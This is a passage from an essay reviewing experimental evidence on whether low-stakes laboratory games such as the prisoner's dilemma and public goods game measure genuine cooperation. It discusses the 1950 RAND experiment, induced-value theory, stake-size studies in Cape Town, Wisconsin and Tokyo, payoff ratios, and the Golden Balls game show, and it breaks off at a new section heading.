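# Do small-stakes laboratory games measure real cooperation? Stakes, hypothetical pay, known endings and random play

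## The games, how players are paid, and what is in dispute

Economists and psychologists study cooperation using social dilemmas, in which each person does best by pursuing their own interest, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off when all do so than when all cooperate. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) gives tax evasion, resource conservation and climate change as real examples. In the laboratory, an experimenter gives people small sums of money, sets rules that turn their choices into earnings, and records how much they cooperate. The two standard games are the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The databank covers 2,636 studies, published between 1958 and 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies.

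People in these experiments often cooperate when pure self-interest would lead them not to. The dispute is over whether this is real cooperation. The sums are small and sometimes hypothetical, players often know which round will be the last, and some choices that look cooperative may be mistakes or guesses. Any of these could produce cooperation that would not occur in other settings, or hide cooperation that would. All of them except hypothetical pay were already possible concerns about the first such experiment.

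### A hundred rounds for pennies

In January 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two people play the same game a hundred times at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The players communicated nothing but their choices, and they knew the number of rounds in advance. The payoffs below are in cents, with Player 1's first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
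|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets half a cent for cooperating and a whole cent for defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 loses a cent by cooperating and loses nothing by defecting. Defecting therefore pays Player 1 more either way, and the same holds for Player 2. But if both defect, they earn 0 and ½ cent, when they could have earned ½ and 1 by cooperating. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it a little later, after he saw the game on Dresher's blackboard and made up a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better to confess although both would do better if neither did. The Stanford Encyclopedia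 of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the common interpretation, a conflict between individual and group rationality.

Flood and Dresher wanted a hard test of a new idea, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the hundred-round game, the only equilibrium outcome is for both players to defect in every round. That would have paid Player 1 nothing and Player 2 50 cents, while unbroken cooperation would have paid them 50 cents and $1. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that they actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

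According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma*, the subjects were the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, also of RAND, so they were hardly naive. The economist Barkley Rosser wrote, in an account reprinted by Econlib (2013), that Alchian's opponent tried cooperating first and Alchian was slow to reciprocate. This matches the record of play in Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, where Player 2 makes the first move towards cooperation, so Alchian was presumably Player 1.

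Player 1 cooperated in 68 rounds and Player 2 in 78. Only one division of the 100 rounds matches both these counts and the players' earnings: 60 rounds of mutual cooperation, 14 of mutual defection, 18 in which only Player 1 defected, and 8 in which only Player 2 did. Cooperation took about ten rounds to get going, and both players cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Player 1 defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

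The players also wrote comments, which are the best evidence of why cooperation kept breaking down in between. Player 1 disliked earning less than his partner and occasionally defected to make up some of the difference. Player 2 punished him in the following round and wrote things like "The stinker" in his log. At most a cent and a half was at stake in each of these choices, so the two men were plainly playing for something besides the money.

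Flood and Dresher read the result as evidence that people do not, in general, play equilibrium strategies. In his published report, *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood suggested that people who face the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one, if there is one. He also printed an objection from John Nash, which Roth quotes in full. Nash wrote that the experiment was really "one large multimove game", and that nobody could treat its rounds as a hundred separate tests. A strategy in such a game is a complete plan, including how to react to what the other player has done so far. Nash's example was to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect ever after.

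Two players who both follow that plan are extremely close to equilibrium but not quite in it, because each would gain by defecting in the last round, when no punishment can follow. The best deviation against a partner who follows the plan is to cooperate 99 times and defect once, at the end, which earns Player 1 an extra half a cent and Player 2 an extra cent. Nash pointed out that the plan would be an exact equilibrium if there were no fixed last round. Because a hundred rounds is so long, he did not expect anyone to reason all the way from the last round back to the first. He expected players to behave roughly as they would in a game with no fixed end, plus "a little flurry of aggressiveness" near the finish.

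Flood and Dresher kept to their interpretation, but Nash has the stronger argument on the main point. A player who defects now can lose money later if the same partner is there to retaliate, so cooperation in round 40 is not evidence that he would cooperate with a stranger he will never meet again. Nash's objection does not make the theory's prediction correct, since Nash himself said that permanent defection was still the only strict equilibrium. Nor does it explain why the pair together earned only $1.05 of a possible $1.50, an inefficiency Nash found "really striking". All of this rests on a single pair of players.

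Nash also said he would have rotated the partners and told nobody what the others had chosen until all the trials were over. That would have turned the long game into something like a set of one-shot games with different partners. In 1954, after running their own experiments, he and three co-authors warned other experimenters against keeping the same players together.

### The public goods game

Many of the situations that interest economists involve more than two people, and a choice of how much to give as well as whether to. The public goods game covers these. Each of $n$ people receives an endowment $e$ and decides how much of it, $g_i$, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, whether or not they gave anything. Player $i$ then earns

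$$\pi_i = e - g_i + m\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n)$$

The number $m$ is the marginal per capita return (MPCR): what each member, the giver included, receives from one unit contributed.

Take four players with 20 units each and $m = 0.5$. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each player earns $0.5 \times 80 = 40$. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes everything and the others nothing, that player gets back only $0.5 \times 20 = 10$, while the other three have their 20 plus the same 10, which makes 30. The rest of the cases, where everyone gives all or nothing, look like this from one player's seat:

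| Number of the other three who contribute everything | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 |

Keeping the money earns the player 10 more in every row. Each unit contributed brings back $m$ to the player, so it changes their own earnings by $m - 1$, here a loss of half a unit, whatever the others do. A player who wants only to earn as much as possible from a single round therefore contributes nothing. But each unit contributed brings the group $n \times m = 2$ units, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

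Both halves of the dilemma need $m$ to lie between $1/n$ and 1. At $m = 1$ or above, contributing no longer costs the giver anything; at $1/n$ or below, the group gains nothing from it. With four players the limits are 0.25 and 1. (Spadaro and colleagues state the same condition for the total multiplier, $n \times m$, which has to lie between 1 and the size of the group.)

A public goods game with two players and an all-or-nothing choice is a prisoner's dilemma. If $m = 0.75$ and the endowment is still 20, two contributors earn 30 each, two non-contributors earn 20 each, and a lone contributor earns 15 while the partner earns 35. Results from one game therefore bear on the other, although a prisoner's dilemma records only whether a player cooperates, not how much they contribute as in a public goods game.

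### What the money is for

This arithmetic predicts behavior only if the players care about their earnings. Roth traces the practice of paying players to ensure that they do to a dispute unrelated to cooperation. In 1931 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked people to make many imaginary choices between bundles of hats, coats and shoes, and fitted curves to their answers. In 1942 W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman replied that such answers were worthless, because people in such an artificial situation could not know what they would really choose. By the end of the 1950s experimental economists were mostly paying people according to their decisions. Psychologists often did not, and journals in the two fields still differ on this.

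Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, explained the purpose of paying players with his theory of induced value, which he set out in *Experimental economics* (1976) and developed in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). An experimenter cannot observe what people want. But if everyone prefers more money to less, other things equal, the experimenter can attach money to abstract choices to give players known preferences over those choices, without knowing how much any player enjoys a dollar.

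One of Smith's own examples comes close to the public goods game. A player who keeps $y$ units of a private good while the group provides $X$ units of a public one receives $V(y, X)$ in cash, and that cash is worth some unknown $U(V)$ to them. The rate at which they should be willing to give up the private good for the public one is

$$\frac{U' \, V_X}{U' \, V_y} = \frac{V_X}{V_y}$$

where the subscripts mark the extra cash from one more unit of each good. The unknown taste for money, $U'$, cancels. In the public goods game $V = y + mX$, so the ratio is just $m$. A unit in the pot ought to be worth exactly half a unit in the pocket when $m = 0.5$, to rich and poor players alike.

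The cancelling works only under conditions that Smith set out, and Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, go through the list as it stood in 1982. Earnings must depend on choices in a way that the players know and understand. A fee for turning up fails this test because everyone gets it whatever they do. The rewards must also be large enough to outweigh whatever else the players care about during the session, including the effort of thinking. Smith paid traders in his market experiments a commission of five cents a trade so that the bother of trading would not put them off. The RAND game looks shaky by that standard, because half a cent is a small reward to weigh against boredom, curiosity or a grudge.

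Smith's other condition is privacy, which means each subject should know only their own rewards. He wanted it because people are not always "autonomous own-reward maximizers". They may be generous or envious, or want things to be fair, and any of these would disturb the values the experimenter is trying to induce. Hiding the other traders' payoffs mostly solves this problem in a market experiment. Doing the same in a cooperation experiment would remove the behavior being studied, because a player who cannot tell what a contribution does for the others cannot be said to cooperate with them. Healy asks his students whether an experimenter should want to rule out concern for others at all.

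If a player in a social dilemma cares what happens to the others, the money they receive is only part of their payoff. Suppose they value each unit that another member receives as much as a fraction $a$ of a unit of their own. In the four-person game, contributing one more unit costs them 0.5 and brings the other three a total of 1.5. They will want to contribute whenever $1.5a$ exceeds 0.5, that is, whenever $a$ is more than a third. Giving everything is then their best choice rather than a mistake. The numbers in the table above are correct, but they leave out the value this player places on what the others receive.

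The rules imply that a self-interested player contributes nothing. When a real player does contribute, the contribution alone does not show why. The player may care about the others, hope to encourage them in later rounds, have misread the instructions, or have picked a number more or less at random. Researchers who take contributions as a direct measure of goodwill are assuming that the last two are rare.

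### An early complaint

Doubts about that assumption arose quickly. Two of the follow-ups to the RAND experiment, published in 1959 and 1960, paid their players real money, but Roth notes that the experimenters still wondered whether very small payoffs were any different from hypothetical ones. The results also conflicted. Several early studies found little cooperation even in repeated play, while Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found a good deal more. Lave attributed the difference to technique, since economists and psychologists were interested in different things and ran their sessions accordingly.

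Two psychologists, Knox and Douglas, put the criticism most bluntly in 1971, in *Trivial Incentives, Marginal Comprehension, and Dubious Generalizations from Prisoner's Dilemma Studies*. They argued that players had too little at stake to care and understood too little of the game, and that researchers were drawing conclusions about real conflicts from what these players did. In Smith's later terms, the first complaint is that the rewards do not outweigh everything else on the players' minds, and the second is that players do not grasp how their choices lead to rewards. These are separate problems, because a larger prize does not help someone who has misread the payoff table, except perhaps by prompting them to read it again.

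Messé (1971) tested the two complaints together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the instructions, people's reason for taking part, and the size of the rewards. Cooperation was higher when the instructions were clearer and when participants had come to earn money rather than research credit. The size of the rewards made no significant difference, but one null result is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

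In the first effect, a better explanation of the game produced more cooperation. That makes sense in a repeated game, where players have to see that mutual cooperation earns them more over many rounds before they try it. In a one-shot game, where defecting always earns more, clear instructions could easily reduce cooperation. Poor comprehension may therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on the game.

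Messé concluded that the earlier studies, which ran for fewer than fifty rounds and found low cooperation, were not valid models of real-life conflict. Whether this strong conclusion follows depends on what those studies were for.

### Levels, treatment effects and individual differences

"Measuring real cooperation" can mean measuring how much people cooperate (a level, like the 68 and 78 rounds in the RAND game), how cooperation changes when the conditions do (a treatment effect, like the rise Messé got from clearer instructions), or who cooperates more than whom (an individual difference). A game may measure one of these well and another badly, and much of the argument over small-stakes experiments comes from people who have different measures in mind.

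Suppose that misunderstanding adds 4 units to the average contribution in every condition of a public goods experiment. Players who understood the game would have given 4 units on average with a low marginal per capita return and 8 with a higher one, but the experimenter records 8 and 12. Both averages are too high, the first by a factor of two, but the 4-unit difference between them is correct. The experiment can therefore show whether a higher return increases contributions. The 8 units are not proof that people are naturally generous, because half of that amount comes from misunderstanding.

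A laboratory game can also misestimate a treatment effect if it distorts behaviour more in one condition than in another. For example, an experiment might let players pay to punish those who contribute little. If punishing costs a few pennies, players may punish freely, and contributions may rise because people fear being punished. If it cost a week's wages, players might punish less. The experiment could then measure cooperation without punishment fairly accurately and still overstate how much punishment raises it.

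Individual differences are the hardest to measure, because averaging across players no longer helps. If players' choices contain a lot of random variation, it can cancel out across a few hundred people and leave the mean accurate, but a single choice is still a poor guide to the person who made it. When half the variance in contributions is such noise, a true correlation of 0.4 between a player's cooperativeness and some behaviour outside the laboratory will appear as about 0.28, because noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of the share of variance that is real. A weak correlation with behaviour elsewhere might therefore mean that the game measures the wrong thing, or only that one choice is too noisy a measure of the right thing.

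The RAND players show how unreliable this last use can be. Player 1 cooperated in ten fewer rounds than Player 2, but the gap may reflect the payoffs more than either man's character, because Player 1 earned half as much as Player 2 from every round of mutual cooperation and resented it.

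## Raising the stakes in controlled experiments

Knox and Douglas suspected that players cooperate in small games because they have too little at stake to care. If so, players should cooperate less when an experimenter multiplies every payoff by the same number. This raises the stakes, but defecting still earns the same percentage more than cooperating.

A purely self-interested player defects at every stake. The effect of higher stakes on cooperation therefore depends on why the other players cooperate.

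### What each motive predicts

If a unit is worth ten cents in the earlier two-person public goods game with $m = 0.75$ and 20 units each, contributing everything costs a player 50 cents, whatever the partner does, and brings the partner 1.50 dollars. If the experimenter multiplies all payoffs by $k$, the cost becomes $0.50k$ dollars and the partner's gain $1.50k$ dollars.

Suppose that cooperating gives a player some satisfaction, such as the pleasure of behaving decently, that is worth $w$ dollars to them at any stake. They cooperate when $w > 0.50k$, a condition that gets harder to meet as $k$ rises. Now suppose instead that the satisfaction comes from the partner's gain, and that the player again values each dollar the partner gains at a fraction $a$ of a dollar of their own. They cooperate when $1.50k \times a > 0.50k$. The $k$ cancels, so anyone with $a$ above a third cooperates at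 any stake.

The table shows what a population of each kind would do if $w$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.50 dollars and $a$ any value from 0 to 1.

| Multiplier $k$ | Cost of cooperating | Partner's gain | Cooperators, if satisfaction is fixed | Cooperators, if it grows with the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $1.50 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | $1.00 | $3.00 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | $2.50 | $7.50 | 0% | 67% |

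At the lowest stake, people who get a fixed satisfaction from cooperating look identical to people whose satisfaction grows with the money. If satisfaction grows with the money, a game for pennies is as good as an expensive one, but if it is fixed, the game for pennies is a poor guide to what people do when a month's rent is at stake.

Real people probably have some of both motives. A player with both cooperates when $w > k(0.50 - 1.50a)$. With $a = 0.2$ and $w$ = 50 cents, that player cooperates until the stakes reach two and a half times the original and then stops, while a player with $a$ above a third never stops. Cooperation in a mixed population would fall at first and then level off. (Careless choice could produce a fall too, if people make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more.)

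### Fivefold stakes in Cape Town and Wisconsin

Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006, *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?*) tested whether higher stakes change cooperation among 120 pupils, about 16 years old, at a school in Cape Town. The pupils played once in groups of four, with 20 units each and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. A unit was worth 1.5 rand in the low-stakes condition and 7.5 rand in the high-stakes condition. Contributing everything therefore cost a pupil a net 15 or 75 rand, at a time when casual labor in South Africa paid between 5 and 25 rand an hour.

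Pupils contributed an average of 34.4% of their endowment at low stakes and 32.9% at high stakes. They then played a second game in new groups, where they could pay to punish other members after seeing their contributions. Average contributions in that game were 41.2% at low stakes and 40.9% at high stakes. Kocher and colleagues concluded that findings at ordinary laboratory stakes extend to considerable sums.

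I would be more careful, because contributions differ so much from person to person that 120 pupils are too few to detect a moderate effect. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) based its sample size on a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, taken from an earlier experiment. If the Cape Town contributions varied as much, and half the pupils were in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of higher stakes runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 10. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was about 16 points, nearly half of what the low-stakes pupils gave. So the result rules out the collapse in the fixed-satisfaction column of the table, but not a one-third drop in contributions.

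Punishment may have been more sensitive to the stakes. Each punishment point cost one unit and took three from its target, so the price of a point rose with the stakes, from 1.5 to 7.5 rand. A quarter of the pupils punished someone at low stakes, compared with 17% at high stakes. This is consistent with people punishing less when it costs more, but with so few punishers the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

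Even pupils in the low-stakes condition earned about 65 rand in a little over two hours, more than most casual workers would have, so the experiment compared good pay with very good pay. Amir and colleagues (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, tested much smaller stakes and found no significant difference in public goods contributions between playing for nothing and playing for stakes of a dollar.

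The only earlier test that Kocher and colleagues knew of pointed towards a fall in contributions at higher stakes. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published it in 1980 and described it again in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (1981). They recruited high school students in Wisconsin by telephone and told each one that they belonged to a group of 80. Each student had 225 tokens, worth one cent each if the student kept them and about 2.2 cents each to the whole group if the student invested them. Students invested 42% of their tokens on average. When Marwell and Ames multiplied all the payoffs by five, other students invested between 28% and 35%.

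The high-stakes result is a range because new interviewers joined the project for that experiment, and the students' investments differed systematically according to who had interviewed them. Marwell and Ames prefer the 35%, which comes from the more experienced interviewers. That would make the fall only 7 points, but the low-stakes figure is also uncertain because it comes from just 32 students. Another 96 students, who played minor variants of the same game at the same stakes, invested 53%. When 32 students who had already taken part played again for doubled payoffs, they invested 47%, so doubling the stakes produced no visible fall.

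Marwell and Ames asked whether everyone free rides completely, and their high-stakes result shows fairly clearly that people do not. A student who invested 70 tokens gave up a guaranteed $3.50 to benefit strangers. The two researchers conceded that hardly anyone would contribute if the stakes were high enough, since few people would put a guaranteed $100,000 into such a pot.

### The same people at several stakes

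Each person in the Cape Town comparison saw only one stake. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) showed each person three stakes in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, and the results look very different.

The players were 479 residents of suburban Tokyo, none of them students. In each game, a player received 300, 800 or 1,500 yen (roughly $2.50 to $12.50) and chose whether to keep it or give it to a random partner. The experimenters doubled any money given. The partner had the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone played nine games, three at each stake. In one of the three they decided at the same time as their partner, in another they moved first, and in the third they moved second, already knowing the partner's choice.

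When the players moved simultaneously, 84.6% cooperated at 300 yen. Of those who kept their money at 1,500 yen, 74.6% cooperated at 300 yen. These figures imply that at least 39% of all players still cooperated at 1,500 yen, so cooperation fell by at most about 45 points. A drop near that size would have been obvious in Cape Town.

In the first experiment, players faced the stakes in a fixed order and changed roles, so Yamagishi and colleagues ran a second to check that neither had produced the effect. This time, 162 students each played 30 simultaneous-move games, ten at each stake of 100, 200 and 400 yen, in random order and with a new partner every time. Cooperation again fell steeply as the stake rose. Yet the students' overall rate, 45%, was almost the same as the 47% among people aged 20 to 24 in the first experiment, although the sums were about a quarter as large. The students responded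 to a stake's size relative to the others they saw, and hardly at all to the amount itself.

The first group of players also played a game with a single stake of 1,000 yen and could give any part of it in steps of 100. They gave 31.9% on average. This is close to the cooperation rate at 1,500 yen in the nine-game experiment and far below the rate at 800, which suggests that seeing several stakes raised cooperation at the lower ones. Of the 151 people who gave nothing in the single game, 71.5% cooperated at 300 yen, 49% at 800 and 24.5% at 1,500 when they saw all three stakes. The 40 people who gave everything cooperated 90%, 90% and 82.5% of the time.

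Yamagishi and colleagues call the people who switched "moral bargain hunters." In their account, many people like to think of themselves as decent, and cooperating gives them evidence that they are. Someone who sees a list of prices can get that evidence where it costs less. Cooperating in all three of the 300-yen games costs 900 yen in total, less than cooperating once at 1,500.

They considered a rival explanation, that players try cooperating at 300 yen because they lose little if the partner defects, and because they might expect partners to be friendlier when little is at stake. But a second mover who has already seen the partner cooperate runs no such risk, and second movers also cooperated less as the stakes rose. I think this shows that risk is not the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, since the effect was weaker among second movers: 59.9% of those who defected at 1,500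 yen cooperated at 300, compared with 74.6% in the simultaneous game.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. Players could give part of their money in the single game but had to give all or nothing in the others, where someone who wanted to give half might have given everything. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge this difference but doubt that it matters. The bigger weakness is that nobody played the single game at 300 yen, so we cannot tell how much of the high cooperation at 300 yen comes from the list and how much from the small stake itself.

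Even so, it is fairly clear why comparisons between people and comparisons within a person disagree. Someone who faces one game has nothing to measure the stake against. Keeping 1,500 yen is more tempting than keeping 300, but it also causes more guilt, and Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that the two grow together, as in the proportional column of the table. A person who sees several stakes side by side can tell which act of decency is cheap. They can also see that the stake keeps changing, and may guess that the experimenters want to know how they respond to it. Yamagishi and colleagues accept that this could have heightened the effect. They argue that it is an artifact only if people don't care about being decent in ordinary life, where they also meet cheap and expensive chances to help. (Contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls* also cooperated less when the stakes were larger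 in absolute and in relative terms, as Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found.)

Comparing separate groups shows whether average cooperation would change if a laboratory paid more, while comparing each person with themselves shows whether people help more readily in small matters than in large ones. Average cooperation might hardly change with pay even if the same people would desert their partners when more was at stake.

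The choice of stake also matters when comparing how cooperative people are. The amount people gave in the single game correlated at 0.49 with their cooperation at 1,500 yen, but at only 0.29 with their cooperation at 300 yen. When nearly everyone cooperates because it costs little, a person's cooperation is weak evidence of how cooperative they are.

### Bargaining, giving and trust

Experimenters have tested the effect of stakes far more often in games that are not social dilemmas. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects; if they reject, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject, so whatever the first player hands over is a gift.

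Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants, all playing for real money. They measured, in standard deviations, how much larger a share people offered at low stakes than at high stakes. The difference was 0.02 in the ultimatum game, which is practically zero, and 0.14 in the dictator game, which is small but statistically significant. Their explanation is that giving away half of $1,000 hurts more than giving away half of $10, but proposers in the ultimatum game also have more to lose from a rejection at high stakes, so they keep their offers up.

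The dictator experiments suggest that the effect grows as the difference in stakes grows. Larney and colleagues' fitted line gives an effect of 0.20 for a tenfold difference and 0.44 for a hundredfold one. This trend rests on 18 comparisons and is significant only in a one-sided test. But it matters for interpreting the older literature, because the median dictator experiment had a top stake of $20. Larney and colleagues also point out that early experimenters were reassured by null results from experiments too small to be informative. One such experiment compared $10 with $100 among 40 people, and its estimated effect was 0.33, more than twice the average.

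The largest stakes come from villages in Northeast India, where Andersen and colleagues ran an ultimatum game with 916 participants for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) puts these sums at between 1.6 and 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered smaller shares and responders rejected offers less often. However, *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* points out that the experimenters had told proposers that the lowest positive offer was the rational one, and almost all offers were under 30% even at the lowest stake. Stakes may affect offers differently where people start closer to an even split.

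The responders' behavior fits the fixed-satisfaction account well. Rejecting an insulting offer of a fifth costs 4 rupees when the stake is 20 rupees, but 4,000 rupees, or months of wages, when it is 20,000. According to the review by Yamagishi and colleagues, rejections also became rarer at higher stakes in Slovakia and Indonesia, while offers hardly changed. The fall in punishment among the Cape Town pupils, if it was real, fits the same pattern.

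The same review covers a trust game in Bangladesh. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The stakes ranged from 40 to 1,000 taka, which was about 18 days of average income. Senders trusted significantly less at higher stakes, but receivers returned as much as before. Only senders risk a loss, so fear of losing a large sum could explain the difference without any change in generosity.

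*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021) studies pure giving, this time to charity. Participants entered a lottery for 5, 100 or 1,000 euros, with about 170 people at each level, and pledged a share of the prize before they knew whether they had won. The share fell as the prize rose, but people still pledged about 20% of 1,000 euros, a month's salary for someone their age. The number who pledged half was stable across all three prizes, while pledging everything, the most common choice in experiments of this kind, disappeared at high stakes. This pattern would fit a mixed population in which some people give a constant share and others give very generously only when the prize is small.

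The sharpest effect of stakes comes from the centipede game, in which players take turns either ending the game and taking the larger part of a pot or passing and letting it grow. Cooperation depends on several people trusting each other in sequence. Backward induction, or reasoning from the last move to the first, implies that a self-interested player ends the game at once. *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust* (Parco, Rapoport and Stein, 2002) found that groups of three came close to this prediction when they played many times with changing partners for unusually high stakes. Players with smaller stakes behaved very differently. Because everyone played repeatedly, high stakes may have taught people to end the game early as well as making them more selfish, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

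### Changing the ratios instead of the sums

People sometimes say that stakes matter in a prisoner's dilemma when they mean that the relative payoffs matter. The two are easy to confuse because raising just one payoff changes both the total money and the ratios between payoffs.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the ratios separately from one another. Let $R$ be what each player earns when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ what a lone defector earns, and $S$ what a lone cooperator earns. They describe a game by three numbers:

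$$\text{gain} = \frac{R-P}{R}, \qquad \text{temptation} = \frac{T-R}{T}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{P-S}{P}$$

The gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is $(R-P)/R$, the temptation to defect on a cooperator is $(T-R)/T$, and the risk of cooperating with a defector is $(P-S)/P$. Multiplying every payoff by a positive $k$ changes none of these ratios. For example, $T = 600$, $R = 500$, $P = 200$ and $S = 90$ give a gain of 0.60, a temptation of 0.17 and a risk of 0.55, and so do payoffs ten times as large.

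After a preliminary experiment with 62 people, Gächter and colleagues built eight games that combined a low and a high value of each number. In one experiment, 162 students and 160 online workers each played all eight games, without learning any results until the end. In another, 1,609 online workers each played one game. The table shows the average cooperation rate across the four games at each value.

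| | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.20 → 0.60 | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |
| Temptation 0.17 → 0.38 | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| Risk 0.55 → 0.90 | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |

A larger gain from mutual cooperation raised cooperation in every column. Greater temptation lowered it by about ten points when people saw several games and made no difference when they saw one. As with stake size, people respond to how much they give up by cooperating when they can compare games. The risk of meeting a defector mattered little in either design, which is another reason to doubt that fear of exploitation drove much of the change in the Tokyo experiments.

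Players who saw only one game still responded to the gain, so people do respond to some payoffs when they face a single decision. But Struwe and colleagues found that players ignored a very large change in the return on a public good. In groups of four, each person made one contribution, with a marginal per capita return of either 0.4 or 0.8. At 0.4, giving a pound costs the giver 60 pence and brings the other three £1.20 in total. At 0.8, it costs 20 pence and brings them £2.40. Someone who values the others' money at a fraction $a$ of their own would contribute only if $a$ were above a half in the first case, or above a twelfth in the second.

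Doubling the return on contributions did not raise them. Among 716 people, some from the British public and some Austrian students, those with the higher return gave 0.7 points less on average, with a 95% interval from 6.4 points less to 5.0 more. Doubling the return also doubles what the group can earn, so Struwe and colleagues ran a further condition that kept the group's maximum earnings constant by halving the endowment. People in that condition gave 4.7 points more, with an interval from 0.9 less to 10.3 more. The team's earlier, more complicated experiment with 640 contributors also showed no effect. Contributions averaged 40 to 50% of the endowment throughout, so people were cooperating to some extent.

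People's contributions closely tracked what they expected others to give, and those expectations did not change with the return. Struwe and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments in which people played repeatedly or saw several returns, and a comparable increase raised contributions by 17 to 30 points.

Across the literature, payoff ratios affect cooperation. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analyzed 2,340 cooperation rates using an index, $K = (R-P)/(T-S)$, which is higher when the players' interests conflict less. For a public goods game, $T$ is what a lone non-contributor earns and $S$ what a lone contributor earns. Cooperation was higher where $K$ was higher, although the index accounted for under 2% of the variation between studies. In 74 comparisons within 43 studies where experimenters deliberately changed the conflict of interest, more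 conflict lowered cooperation by about half a standard deviation. The distribution of these results suggests publication bias, so the true effect is probably smaller.

We can judge how surprising Struwe and colleagues' result is by using the relationship that Jin and colleagues estimated. Raising the return from 0.4 to 0.8 in a group of four raises $K$ from 0.33 to 0.85, which should lift contributions from 45% to about 56%. That 11-point rise lies outside both intervals above, though only just outside the one for the halved endowment.

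This makes the flat result in Cape Town harder to interpret. It fits the proportional account, in which people's concern for others grows with the money, so contributions stay the same when the stakes grow fivefold. But that account also predicts a large rise when the cost of giving falls by two thirds and the benefit doubles, and Struwe and colleagues found none. People who make a single decision may instead follow a rule of thumb, such as giving about as much as they expect others to give, with little regard for the price. If so, larger stakes would not change contributions until people abandoned the rule, and the Cape Town result does not show at what sum that would happen.

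## Prisoner's dilemmas played for thousands on television

Universities cannot afford to keep raising the stakes until cooperation collapses, but television producers can raise them further. Each episode of the British game show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, ended with two people who had just met deciding whether to share a jackpot or try to take all of it. The finalists won about £2.8 million in total.

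### Split or steal

Four contestants began each episode with golden balls that hid either a sum of money, from £10 to £75,000, or the word "killer". They showed some of their balls and described the others, truthfully or not. Two rounds of voting then removed two contestants along with their balls. The two finalists drew five balls at random from the eleven still in play. Each cash ball added its value to the jackpot, and each killer ball divided the jackpot so far by ten. After a short conversation, each finalist secretly chose to "split" or "steal". The table shows what a player wins from a jackpot of $x$.

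| | Other player splits | Other player steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Player splits** | $x/2$ | 0 |
| **Player steals** | $x$ | 0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent defects earns less by cooperating than by defecting. In this game, a player whose opponent steals earns nothing either way. Game theorists call this a weak prisoner's dilemma because stealing never pays less than splitting, and pays more only if the other player splits. A player who thinks the other will split with probability $q$ gives up $qx/2$ on average by splitting, which is a quarter of the jackpot at even odds. Van den Assem and van Dolder point out in *Coöperatie in spelshows* that the equal payoffs against a player who steals put the game exactly halfway between a prisoner's dilemma and the game of chicken, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector.

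The payoffs also change what concern for the other player implies. Suppose again that a player values each pound the other wins at a fraction $a$ of a pound of their own. If the other is going to split, splitting only transfers half the jackpot to them, which the player would prefer only if $a$ were above 1. If the other is going to steal, splitting gives them the whole jackpot at no cost to the player, so any positive $a$ is enough. If the two are equally likely, the player splits when $a$ is more than a third. As in the earlier game, the size of the stake doesn't affect the player's choice.

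### Big peanuts

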